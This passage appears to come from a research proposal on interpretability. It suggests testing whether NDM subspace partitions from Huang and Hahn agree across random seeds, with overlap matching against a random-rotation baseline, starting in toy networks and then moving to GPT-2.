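Huang and Hahn don't report comparing NDM partitions from different seeds, and no later study appears to have done so. This gap is significant because NDM's training sometimes gets stuck, as it did in the larger toy networks. Runs with different starting points could mix feature groups in different ways, and comparing the runs would help reveal this.

The runs would need to start from different random rotations. Huang and Hahn started their toy tests from the identity matrix, which leaves the original axes unchanged. If every run began there, the runs could agree only because they shared a starting point. The runs should also use different samples of text, because NDM's results depend on the text.

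One could compare two partitions by calculating the overlap O between every pair of subspaces and finding the best one-to-one matching. Two unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 have an average overlap of 0.08, but the baseline would be higher because matching selects the best pairs. Applying the same matching to random rotations with the same subspace sizes would give this baseline. If the partitions had different numbers of subspaces, some would be unmatched, which would indicate splitting or merging.

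Even two correct partitions might not agree perfectly. In the 12-dimensional toy network, each of NDM's two six-dimensional subspaces includes one extra direction from the two dimensions that neither group uses, and nothing determines which one. If these extra directions are random in two correct runs, the average overlap between the runs is (5 + 0.5)/6 = 0.92. The best matching of two equal halves always scores at least 0.5. Weighting directions by variance would remove the effect of the unused dimensions.

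The toy networks with 32 and 64 dimensions would be a good place to start, because their true groups are known and NDM sometimes fails on them. If the mixed subspaces change from run to run while the correct ones recur, agreement could help identify the doubtful parts of a GPT-2 partition. If the same mixtures appear every time, high agreement in GPT-2 would be little evidence that NDM had found the right subspaces.
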